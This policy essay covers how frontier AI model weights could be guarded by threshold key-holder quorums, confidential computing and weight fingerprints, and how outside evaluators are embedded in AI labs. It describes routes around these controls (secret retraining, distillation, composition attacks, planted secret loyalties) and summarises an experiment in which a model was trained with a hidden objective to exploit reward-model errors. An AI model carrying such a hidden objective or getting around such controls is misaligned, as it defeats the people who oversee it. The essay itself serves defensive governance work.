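Raising the threshold makes it harder for corrupt holders to gain control of the weights, but more likely that missing holders will prevent legitimate access. Suppose each holder has an independent 10% chance of being corruptible and is unreachable 5% of the time.

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are corruptible to unlock the weights | Share of the time that too few are available |
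|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost never |
| Any 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

The 0.86% is the chance that at least three of the five holders are corruptible: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856. Under the same rule, lockouts total about ten hours a year. Requiring three of five holders is therefore far better than relying on a single holder, for both corruption and lockouts.

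This assumes that the holders are independent, and a chief executive can easily make them dependent. If he controls one of the five, he needs two of the other four to cooperate and has a 5.2% chance of getting them. If he controls two, the chance is 27%. If he controls three, perhaps because they all report to him, he can unlock the weights whenever he likes. He can also stop everyone else from unlocking them, because the two remaining holders are too few to do so.

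According to *A Comparison of Secret Sharing Schemes Based on Latin Squares and RSA*, Shamir thought his method suited people with conflicting interests who have to cooperate. It lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority veto. But textbook examples often let the most senior person act alone. In *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019), a company vault opens when the combined weight of the access codes reaches five. A manager's code weighs three and a shift leader's one, but the owner's weighs five, so he can open the vault by himself. *On Secure Workflow Decentralisation on the Internet* (2010) describes a scheme in which signing a document takes three shares, so three executives, two vice-presidents or the president alone can sign.

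Neither example is a mistake, since an owner may well be entitled to open his own vault. But a lab with the second scheme could truthfully tell a regulator that unlocking its model takes three shares. The regulator would also have to ask how many shares each holder has and who can dismiss that holder.

### Why an encrypted file is not enough

If three honest holders unlock the weights so that the lab can run its model, they control only that first use. From then on, the key is in the memory of the lab's servers, and an administrator with enough access can copy it or the unlocked weights.

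The lab can't keep the weights encrypted while the model runs. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference (running a model without exposing it or its users' data) that the computation needs full access to the weights. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers, is not yet fast enough for models of this size. The chip that decrypts the weights must therefore enforce the holders' decision by running them only if the quorum has approved, and it must not give them to anyone.

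Three existing technologies do parts of this job. A hardware security module is a hardened device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally, so they never have to leave it. Many modules erase their keys if someone tampers with the case. A module can generate a key and require several people's smartcards before using it, but it has far too little computing power to run a frontier model.

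Confidential computing provides more processing power but less protection. The processor isolates a program and its data and encrypts the memory they use, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. Intel, AMD and Amazon offer versions for ordinary processors, and Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a confidential mode.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what such a machine is running. As the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware and software, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A key holder's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved programs.

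To combine these technologies, a lab could first have the chip prove that it is genuine and running an approved program. Each holder who agrees then sends a share that only this chip can read. With three shares, the chip reconstructs the key inside its closed area, decrypts the weights there and starts work. It erases the key after an agreed period unless the holders renew their approval. No person or ordinary server has the key at any point.

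Each approval should cover one specific act. Otherwise, the chief executive could reuse an approval for a routine test to make a private copy. Companies that look after digital currency have the same problem. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, describes a design in which each member signs an approval and the quorum jointly produces a seal tied to that one operation. Someone who steals the signing keys of enough members to form a quorum still can't produce the seal without those members' secret shares. Porechna works for such a company and designed the system for payments, but a request to copy weights could go through the same two steps.

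Attestation would also help against a hidden exemption like the one in FTX's code. If a lab's program skipped logging for the chief executive's account, its fingerprint would differ from the approved version's, and the holders could refuse to unlock the weights for it. But a fingerprint only identifies a program, so someone the holders trust still has to read the code.

Confidential computing can also make oversight harder. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, want users' requests to stay encrypted until they are inside the closed area, and answers to stay encrypted until they reach an authorised recipient. This would protect a hospital's patients, but it would also hide a chief executive's requests from the lab's security staff. The approved program would need to record who asked for what and encrypt that record for the overseers. Gekker and colleagues say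 organisations still lack monitoring tools that work within these confidentiality limits.

### What exists and what is still research

| Component | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secret sharing and hardware security modules | In routine use for keys |
| Fingerprints of weights | Ordinary software can compute them |
| Confidential computing | On sale; labs and cloud companies are working on large-scale use |
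| Remote attestation | Works on individual makers' products, with no common standard |
| Chips that withstand a state's physical attacks | Research |
| Secure weight module | A proposal, probably several years from production |

The labs' current work falls in the middle of this table. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is developing confidential inference with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, but a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and working systems. Most of these efforts concern running a finished model, but training involves assets that are just as sensitive, including partly trained copies that represent months of computing.

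Present chips are also vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which someone combines several authorised operations to smuggle out data. To prevent this, the chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or run only ready-made bundles of operations already shown to be safe. The SL5 draft lists the feasibility of both ideas among its open questions.

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious design, the secure weight module, which is a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation with them inside. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only the few operations needed to produce a model's answers. The lab could write the weights into its memory only once. Fixed circuits would keep the weights away from the area that handles requests, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip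 did anything unexpected. Present systems have dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if compromised. A single simple device would give an attacker much less to target and might allow a mathematical proof of its main security properties.

Such a module would suit threshold custody very well because administrators could not read the weights out, but nobody has built one. Leading firms estimate that protection against a state's physical attacks needs another 18 months to four years of development, and the finished module would take longer. Its designers hope to keep the loss of speed below about 10%. Because the module would run models but not train them, a dishonest engineer could still plant a secret loyalty during training.

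In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino recommend that the US government prioritize research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware, and start a small pilot with industry to measure the cost of secure inference. Such a pilot could usefully test split custody too. The cryptography is old and reliable, but nobody has published results from a frontier lab that runs its main model under an outside quorum.

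The choice of hardware also affects who has power. In present confidential computing systems, the hardware manufacturer manages the keys by default. If that manufacturer helped a chief executive, or a government forced it to, it could perhaps vouch for a chip that would leak the key. Gekker and colleagues say that who generates, holds and replaces the keys has "significant policy implications" and should be decided early. Bringing in outside key holders will be much harder after a manufacturer has built the keys into thousands of chips.

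### Fingerprints of the weights

A quorum should know which model it is unlocking, and it could check this with the fingerprints that Forethought proposes. A standard hash function turns any file into a 256-bit number. Changing a single parameter out of a trillion changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same number.

If each key holder has the fingerprint, the chip can recompute it while loading the weights and stop if the result doesn't match their copies. This would catch an engineer who replaced the tested model with an altered one. At a gigabyte per second, checking a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes, which is acceptable when a model starts up. The fingerprint is 32 bytes long and doesn't help anyone reconstruct the weights, so outsiders can hold it safely.

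Legitimate changes are the main difficulty. Each fine-tuned version of a model has a new fingerprint with no visible relation to the old one. For each version, the holders would need a record of which model it came from, what data and code the lab used, and who approved the change. Without this record, a mismatch would show only that something had changed, and the lab's engineers could always call it a routine update.

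### How outsiders guard the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system has used outside key holders since 2010. The system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top-level directory, called the root zone, carries digital signatures because a forged copy could send people to false websites. About every three months, a master key signs a set of working keys, which the company Verisign uses to sign the root zone day to day. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, manages the master key.

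PTI can't use the key alone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware security module that contains the key, and three of them must stay while it is active. The officers come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. A different group of seven people holds shares of the key that protects the backups, and it takes five of them to rebuild that key. They must prove once a year that they still have their shares.

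Under the invented odds used above, there is a 2.6% chance that three of seven holders would be corruptible, but only a 0.02% chance that five would be. The lower threshold makes sense for routine work in a guarded room full of witnesses. Rebuilding the backup key is more dangerous, because someone who rebuilt it in secret and also had a backup could use the master key elsewhere.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* says that the officers usually meet four times a year. On 30 April 2026 they met in Culpeper, Virginia, to sign the working key for the third quarter and destroy two old security modules. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast and the audit footage. One of the officers wrote an account of an April 2025 ceremony for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. It names four outside officers, including its author, so the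 ceremony could have gone ahead without one of them.

The officers' smartcards stay at the site in safe-deposit boxes. According to the hosting company Stackscale, each box needs one key from the officer and another from the ceremony's administrator. The public policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so someone who broke into the boxes and the safe that contains the security module would have most of what they needed. The system relies on making a break-in obvious, with guarded rooms, numbered tamper-evident bags, outside auditors and officers who would notice damage to their boxes. Because PTI's staff control the building, the officers can't physically prevent misuse, but they make it very hard to hide.

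Signatures normally last no more than 21 days and expire within 180 days of the ceremony, but the system also has an exception for emergencies. If PTI has good reason to fear that it can't hold a later ceremony, it may produce signatures further in advance and store them securely, provided the two operators and their executives all agree. IANA added the exception in April 2020, presumably because the pandemic had stopped most travel. The exception helps keep the internet running, but it also leaves PTI with signatures that it could release without the officers.

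BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* says threshold control solves a "narrow problem", since it stops one stolen credential or one person's decision from being enough to use the key. The problem is wider at a lab, because a quorum would be approving the use of a secret model for purposes that nobody could list in advance. DNSSEC officers approve a small, public file of a known form, and anyone can check the result afterwards.

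### Which acts should need the quorum

Key holders can't approve every request to a model that answers thousands of them a minute. The root zone's solution would work here too. The holders would meet occasionally to approve a period of use, and the lab would run the model without them between meetings. Every three months, for instance, they could approve a particular set of weights, the program that runs them, and the rules on who may use the model and what the logs must record.

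Between those meetings, the lab should have to come back to them only for rare acts that are hard to undo:

- copying the weights to another site or to portable drives;
- making or running a version without safeguards;
- changing the approved program, the logs or anyone's exemption from them;
- replacing a key holder or altering the threshold.

The last of these matters most because a chief executive who could replace holders one at a time would control three of them after three replacements, and no single replacement would have to look suspicious.

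A longer list would probably weaken the quorum. If the holders had to read 50 requests a day, they would soon approve them without reading. Gekker and colleagues expect this kind of fatigue wherever people have to approve what AI agents do. AI agents could read the requests instead, but agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If all five holders used the lab's own model to check requests, a secret loyalty in that model could mislead all of them at once. The holders should use different companies' models, or read the few important requests themselves.

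Like dual authorization, the quorum would not restrain the chief executive's ordinary use of the model. It can only ensure that the approved program logs his requests and applies the same limits to him as to everyone else. Someone would still have to read the log to catch him misusing the model.

### Who should hold the keys

A lab's own staff know the most about the model and can tell a strange request from a normal one. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence over AI development even when AI could replace them, and giving some of them a share of the key would be one way to do that. If colleagues elected these keyholders, the chief executive would find it harder to install loyalists. But the chief executive would still control their pay and could fire them, so staff keyholders should not be able to form a quorum by themselves.

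Independent directors can ask the chief executive for an explanation, but they may know too little to judge the answer, and they may lose a fight with him if he is popular, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. An outside auditor has the technical knowledge and a reputation to protect. But if the lab's management chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor will want to keep the client.

A company would find it hard to intimidate a government that held shares. Forethought recommends contracts that let both governments and companies veto especially dangerous projects, and suggests spreading some decisions across countries. It cites as a precedent the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which a joint American, British and Canadian committee oversaw work on the atomic bomb. Gekker and colleagues think that secure weight modules could support such international agreements. But officials might attempt the capture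 themselves, so no government should have enough shares to act alone or with the chief executive. If a government takes part, a body that answers to the legislature would be a safer holder than one that answers to the president.

Under a simple three-of-five rule, any three holders can give approval, whether they are insiders or outsiders. Suppose the holders are an executive, an elected employee, a director, an auditor and a public official. If the first three side with the chief executive, he doesn't need approval from the other two.

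The lab could instead encrypt the weights twice, with one key for insiders and another for outsiders. Using the weights would require agreement from two of three insiders and two of three outsiders. A chief executive who controlled every insider would still need two outsiders. If he had a 10% chance of corrupting each one, he would succeed 2.8% of the time instead of always. A thief who had to corrupt two people in each group would succeed 0.08% of the time. This arrangement would cause more delay, because one group or the other would have too few people available 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.12% under the simple rule. That is acceptable for acts that come up a few times a year.

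The outsiders could hold shares without seeing the weights or learning how the lab trained them, because a share reveals nothing about the model. But to understand what they were approving, they would need access to the people who read the code and the logs. Otherwise they would tend to approve whatever the lab proposed.

Holders can also give in to threats. A criminal might threaten their families, and a court or president might order them to cooperate. Holders in different countries would be harder to coerce together, though foreign holders would worry the lab's security team, and export rules might restrict their role. The lab could also delay each approval by a day and notify all six holders before it takes effect. A threatened holder would have time to get help, and two honest ones could notice that something was wrong. The delay and notice wouldn't help if the same government could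 pressure all six.

### Ways around the quorum

A fine-tuned copy is a new set of weights, so a lock on the original doesn't automatically cover it. The chip would have to encrypt every modified version under the same key before storing it, and refuse to export anything else. The lock also doesn't stop anyone from distilling the model's answers into another model. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem even for a perfect secure weight module, because a useful model has to produce answers. They suggest revealing less with each answer and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. The distilled model would probably be less capable than the original, but it might still be good enough for a usurper.

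A chief executive who controls the recipe, the data and the chips could also train the model again without telling the key holders. This would be expensive at first, and hundreds of engineers might notice that computers were unavailable, but the cost would fall. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as RAND's figures suggest, a training run that costs $200 million today would cost about $7 million in three years. A quorum that guards only finished weights therefore protects a new model well but an older one much less. To stop secret retraining, the key holders would also have to approve large training runs, and somebody would have to check how the lab uses its chips.

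Whoever controls the data centre has physical access to the machines. They can't reconstruct the key from two shares, but they can open a server and attack a chip that wasn't designed to withstand physical attack, or keep a copy of the encrypted weights and wait for someone to find a flaw. It would help if another company owned the building. Confidential computing should let a lab run its model on someone else's hardware without having to trust the owner with the weights. The chief executive would then need the owner's help to reach the chips, and the owner would need the key holders' help to use the weights.

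As with dual authorization, an emergency shutdown should not have to wait for anyone's approval. Restarting the model can require the full quorum, because a delay in restarting is usually less harmful than a delay in shutting down. Each key holder could also have the power to pause the model, but that power is open to abuse. If a rival has a 10% chance of corrupting each of six holders, there is a 47% chance that at least one would be willing to shut the lab down. A pause by a single holder should therefore lapse after perhaps two days unless other holders support it.

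The chief executive may argue that some emergencies require starting a model quickly, for example to defend a power grid against a cyberattack. The holders could approve a defensive version in advance, with narrow permitted uses and an expiry date. The lab should not give him a general power to skip the quorum in an emergency, because he would also decide what counted as one.

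## Giving outside overseers access to a secured lab

Outside key holders can refuse to unlock a model, but they depend on someone to tell them what the lab will do with it. If that person works for the chief executive, the key holders are in much the same position as Wirecard's auditors, who relied on paperwork that came through Wirecard. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who are supposed to work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. The agreements differ widely in what the evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

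### What each kind of access can show

Outside testers have often been limited to asking a model questions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it accessed over the internet both the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its write-up.

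Tests like these can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but they are much worse at proving that it doesn't, because the testers may not have asked the right question. They also can't reveal who uses the model inside the company, or what the company's other models can do.

A lab can also show outsiders the evidence for its own safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, calls a review of this evidence a confirmatory assessment, as opposed to a robustness assessment, in which outsiders use their own methods. A confirmatory review can still find faults. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that the report cited. But reviewers who read only what the lab has written may never learn what it left out. METR said of a similar review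 in 2025 that its practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game them.

| Access | What an overseer can establish | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | That it can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard fails | A loyalty that no question triggers; a different model in use inside the lab |
| The lab's risk reports and evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Facts that the lab left out |
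| Weights | What goes on inside the model; whether it matches its fingerprint | Who uses it, and for what |
| Training data and code | What the lab rewarded; traces of a planted loyalty | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Usage logs and access rules | Who asked the model for what; who is exempt from the rules | Use that the logs skip |
| Conversations with staff | Where to look; whether the lab follows its own policies | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to say |

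The Hugging Face inquiry shows that overseers with access to records also need to be able to find out what is missing from them. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They also had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

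### An experiment with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately planted in a model. They first trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, the automated scorers whose ratings steer a model's training. One document might claim that the scorers rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It learned to do whatever it believed the scorers would rate highly, including things the training had never rewarded.

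Four teams who did not know about the objective had three days to look for anything worrying. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective, using searches of the training data, prompts designed to draw the objective out of the model, and tools for studying the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and had no training data, did not find it.

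This is good evidence that access matters, but it comes from one model and four teams, so it can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data or the teams' skill. The teams also knew it was an auditing game, so they had reason to expect a hidden flaw. And the training data contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. Someone planting a secret loyalty would try to leave no such documents, or would keep them out of the set that auditors see. Even so, if a team of researchers with three days could not find an objective that nobody had tried very hard to hide, an evaluator who can only question a model has little chance against a competent plotter.

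### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the most generous agreement so far. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. The company can ask for redactions only in a few categories,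 including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the kind of material it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. In the bottom tier, evaluators such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need permission. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. A trial period is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but it also means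 that evaluators earn the freedom to criticise Anthropic by writing reports that Anthropic approves.

Anthropic had already chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. It describes embedded evaluators in general as people who can follow a company's decisions about building and deploying models, talk directly to employees and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. In October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

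### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer visit planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

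| Agreement | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | No approval needed; redactions in a few categories |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Promised for embedded evaluators in general | Terms unsettled in October |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI if others approach it | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
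| OpenAI and METR | None listed in OpenAI's description | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about models used only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some findings, at Goodfire's choice of time or OpenAI's is unclear |

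Apollo's terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

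The attestation rule has an honest purpose, since an employee may be wrong or may be passing on a rumour. The right to report a refusal makes it awkward for OpenAI to deny something true. The rule on who can talk is much worse for oversight. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation. The company would therefore know that an engineer had approached the assessors before the engineer could explain why they suspected an executive. Employees would face this rule a few weeks after OpenAI fired three safety researchers whose contacts with outsiders it had investigated.

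Anthropic's agreement with METR, as written, meets the September pledges, while OpenAI's agreements with its assessors fall well short of them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack, which any employee would be able to do. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

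OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, and access to unreleased models, source code and training data is far more than outside testers usually get, but it isn't what Altman promised.

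### Who decides what the public reads

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both labs were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that an evaluator might take secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced the agreement with METR.

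The proposal to have a lab employee watch evaluators deserves more suspicion than the ban on working for two labs. Under the ban, evaluators lose some time and knowledge, but it doesn't affect what they can find. But an employee who sits beside them learns which questions they ask and which colleagues answer.

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it internal data and let it interview employees over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate drew on internal models that the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration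 to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

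Outsiders would have struggled to discover any of this without deep access. Anthropic let METR publish conclusions that embarrassed the company shortly before its planned stock market flotation, but it redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". So readers have to trust METR on the main points, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR did at least publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

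Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that detailing what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. This is a fair argument about methods, but a lab can also use it against disclosing almost any detailed evidence of fast progress.

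Those reports do not show how the October agreement works in practice. McCandlish said the work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators, and the terms of that work let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, included nothing from the embedded team by 5 November. Under the narrower terms, Anthropic would presumably have to publish more of the evidence about the speedup, unless it could describe that evidence as architecture.

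### When an architecture is evidence of danger

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the way information passes between them. Suppose a lab found an architecture in which a reasoning model passes on long lists of internal numbers instead of writing out its thoughts. The model might become faster and more capable, but anyone monitoring its reasoning would have very little to read.

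The public would want to know that the lab can no longer read its model's plans, but the sentence in a report that told them could also tell competitors that such a design works, which they would very much like to know. The news report that set off OpenAI's search for a leaker in September was about a technique that stops a lab from reading its model's plans.

Evaluators can get around part of the problem by reporting how a design affects safety without explaining how it works. Suppose a monitor caught 90 out of 100 planted misdeeds in the old model and catches 60 in the new one. Publishing those two numbers would show everyone that oversight had got worse, and would tell a rival's engineers much less than a diagram would. The engineers might still guess the design, since just learning that longer reasoning worked helped rivals a lot in o1's case. If even the numbers reveal too much, a second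 evaluator could read the redacted passage and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. A few more people would then know the secret, but readers would no longer depend on one organisation's word.

Reports on how a lab's leaders use a model rarely need redaction to protect the model's architecture. An evaluator can say that an executive's account was exempt from logging without mentioning the model's design, so redacting such a finding on those grounds would be a reason to ask more questions.

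### Six more people who could leak

Suppose that each of six evaluators has an independent 30% chance of noticing and reporting an abuse by the lab's leaders. The chance that all six miss it or keep quiet is 0.7^6, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one reports it is about 88%. Adding six people to a staff of 1,000 increases the number who could leak by 0.6%. If each person has a 0.1% chance of letting a secret slip, as assumed earlier, the risk of a leak rises by about 0.2 percentage points.

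The 0.6% figure understates the added risk when few people know the secret. If only ten leaders see the whole project, six evaluators who also see all of it raise the number of people worth bribing by 60%, and the chance of a careless leak rises from 1% to 1.6%. That still looks acceptable in return for an 88% chance of catching an abuse. But a foreign intelligence service would probably find an evaluator's broad access more useful than an ordinary engineer's, so the lab should vet evaluators as carefully as its custodians.

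Evaluators' offices may also be easier to break into than a lab. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The Mythos Preview group got in through a contractor's existing access. Anthropic's decision to supply METR's hardware and desks is therefore good security, provided the evidence stays on those machines. But Anthropic could also record what the evaluators look at, so METR would need a promise that Anthropic won't use those records to find out who has been talking to the evaluators.

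The 30% is much harder to defend than the leak figures.

| Each evaluator's chance of noticing and reporting | Chance that at least one of six does | Evaluators needed to match 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 6 |
| 10% | 47% | 21 |
| 5% | 26% | 42 |
| 1% | 6% | 213 |

Lack of time could easily move a lab's evaluators down this table. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and to miss the rest. Letting the lab choose the transcripts and interviewees would do more damage, because a sixth evaluator would see the same selection as the other five and add very little.

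The six also aren't independent, because they work for one organisation under one agreement. If there were a 50% chance that something silenced all of them together, the 88% would fall to 44%. Money is the most obvious thing that could silence them all. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, though AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if it received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue over that period. But the team doing the evaluation might not survive losing Anthropic. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

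METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from the labs, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that they have given it access and free tokens for using their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's position is odder because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz.

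An evaluator that takes no money can still fear losing access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Yet they admitted that they had worried about deterring labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report. The admission is to their credit, but it also suggests that OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone to get a somewhat gentler report. More than 200 researchers have asked in a letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, but a lab can retaliate by not renewing an agreement and say it found a better evaluator. An agreement for several years that the lab can end only for a stated breach would help more than another promise of editorial freedom.

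### Bank examiners and arms inspectors

Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to the way regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners have the legal power to demand any record and order a bank to change, and the bank can't replace them with friendlier ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, charges the banks fees, which the law requires them to pay regardless of what the examiners conclude. METR has none of these powers or protections, but it can tell the public what it finds, whereas examiners' reports are normally confidential.

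Examiners who work inside a bank have not always followed up on signs of trouble. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' consent to meet sales targets. In 2017, the OCC reviewed its own supervision and found that its examiners had known in early 2010 about 700 whistleblower complaints concerning sales incentives. It found no record that they had investigated the cause. The examiners had access, authority and the complaints, so a lab's evaluators could have all three and still do nothing. The OCC now rotates the people in charge of its largest banks, which makes it harder for them to grow too comfortable with a bank. Rotation creates a security problem for a lab, because each new evaluator learns its secrets and still knows them after leaving.

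Arms inspectors have a different problem, since they visit countries that want to hide legitimate military and commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access. When another country demands an inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of banned chemicals. Inspectors may choose at random which buildings to enter. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way. No country has demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a real dispute.

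The duty to offer an alternative is the part of managed access most worth copying. According to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. A managed-access rule would also allow this, but it would require OpenAI to give Apollo another way to answer its question. For example, a lab that won't show an evaluator a piece of training code could let the evaluator test what the code produces.

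Random sampling would also reveal little of the lab's private information. Suppose a chief executive has sent the newest model 10,000 requests, and 20 of them concern a senator's finances. An evaluator who reads a random tenth has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the lab picks the thousand requests, it could leave out all 20, much as Theranos showed inspectors the wrong machines. The other 9,000 requests stay private, as does everything about how the lab trained the model.

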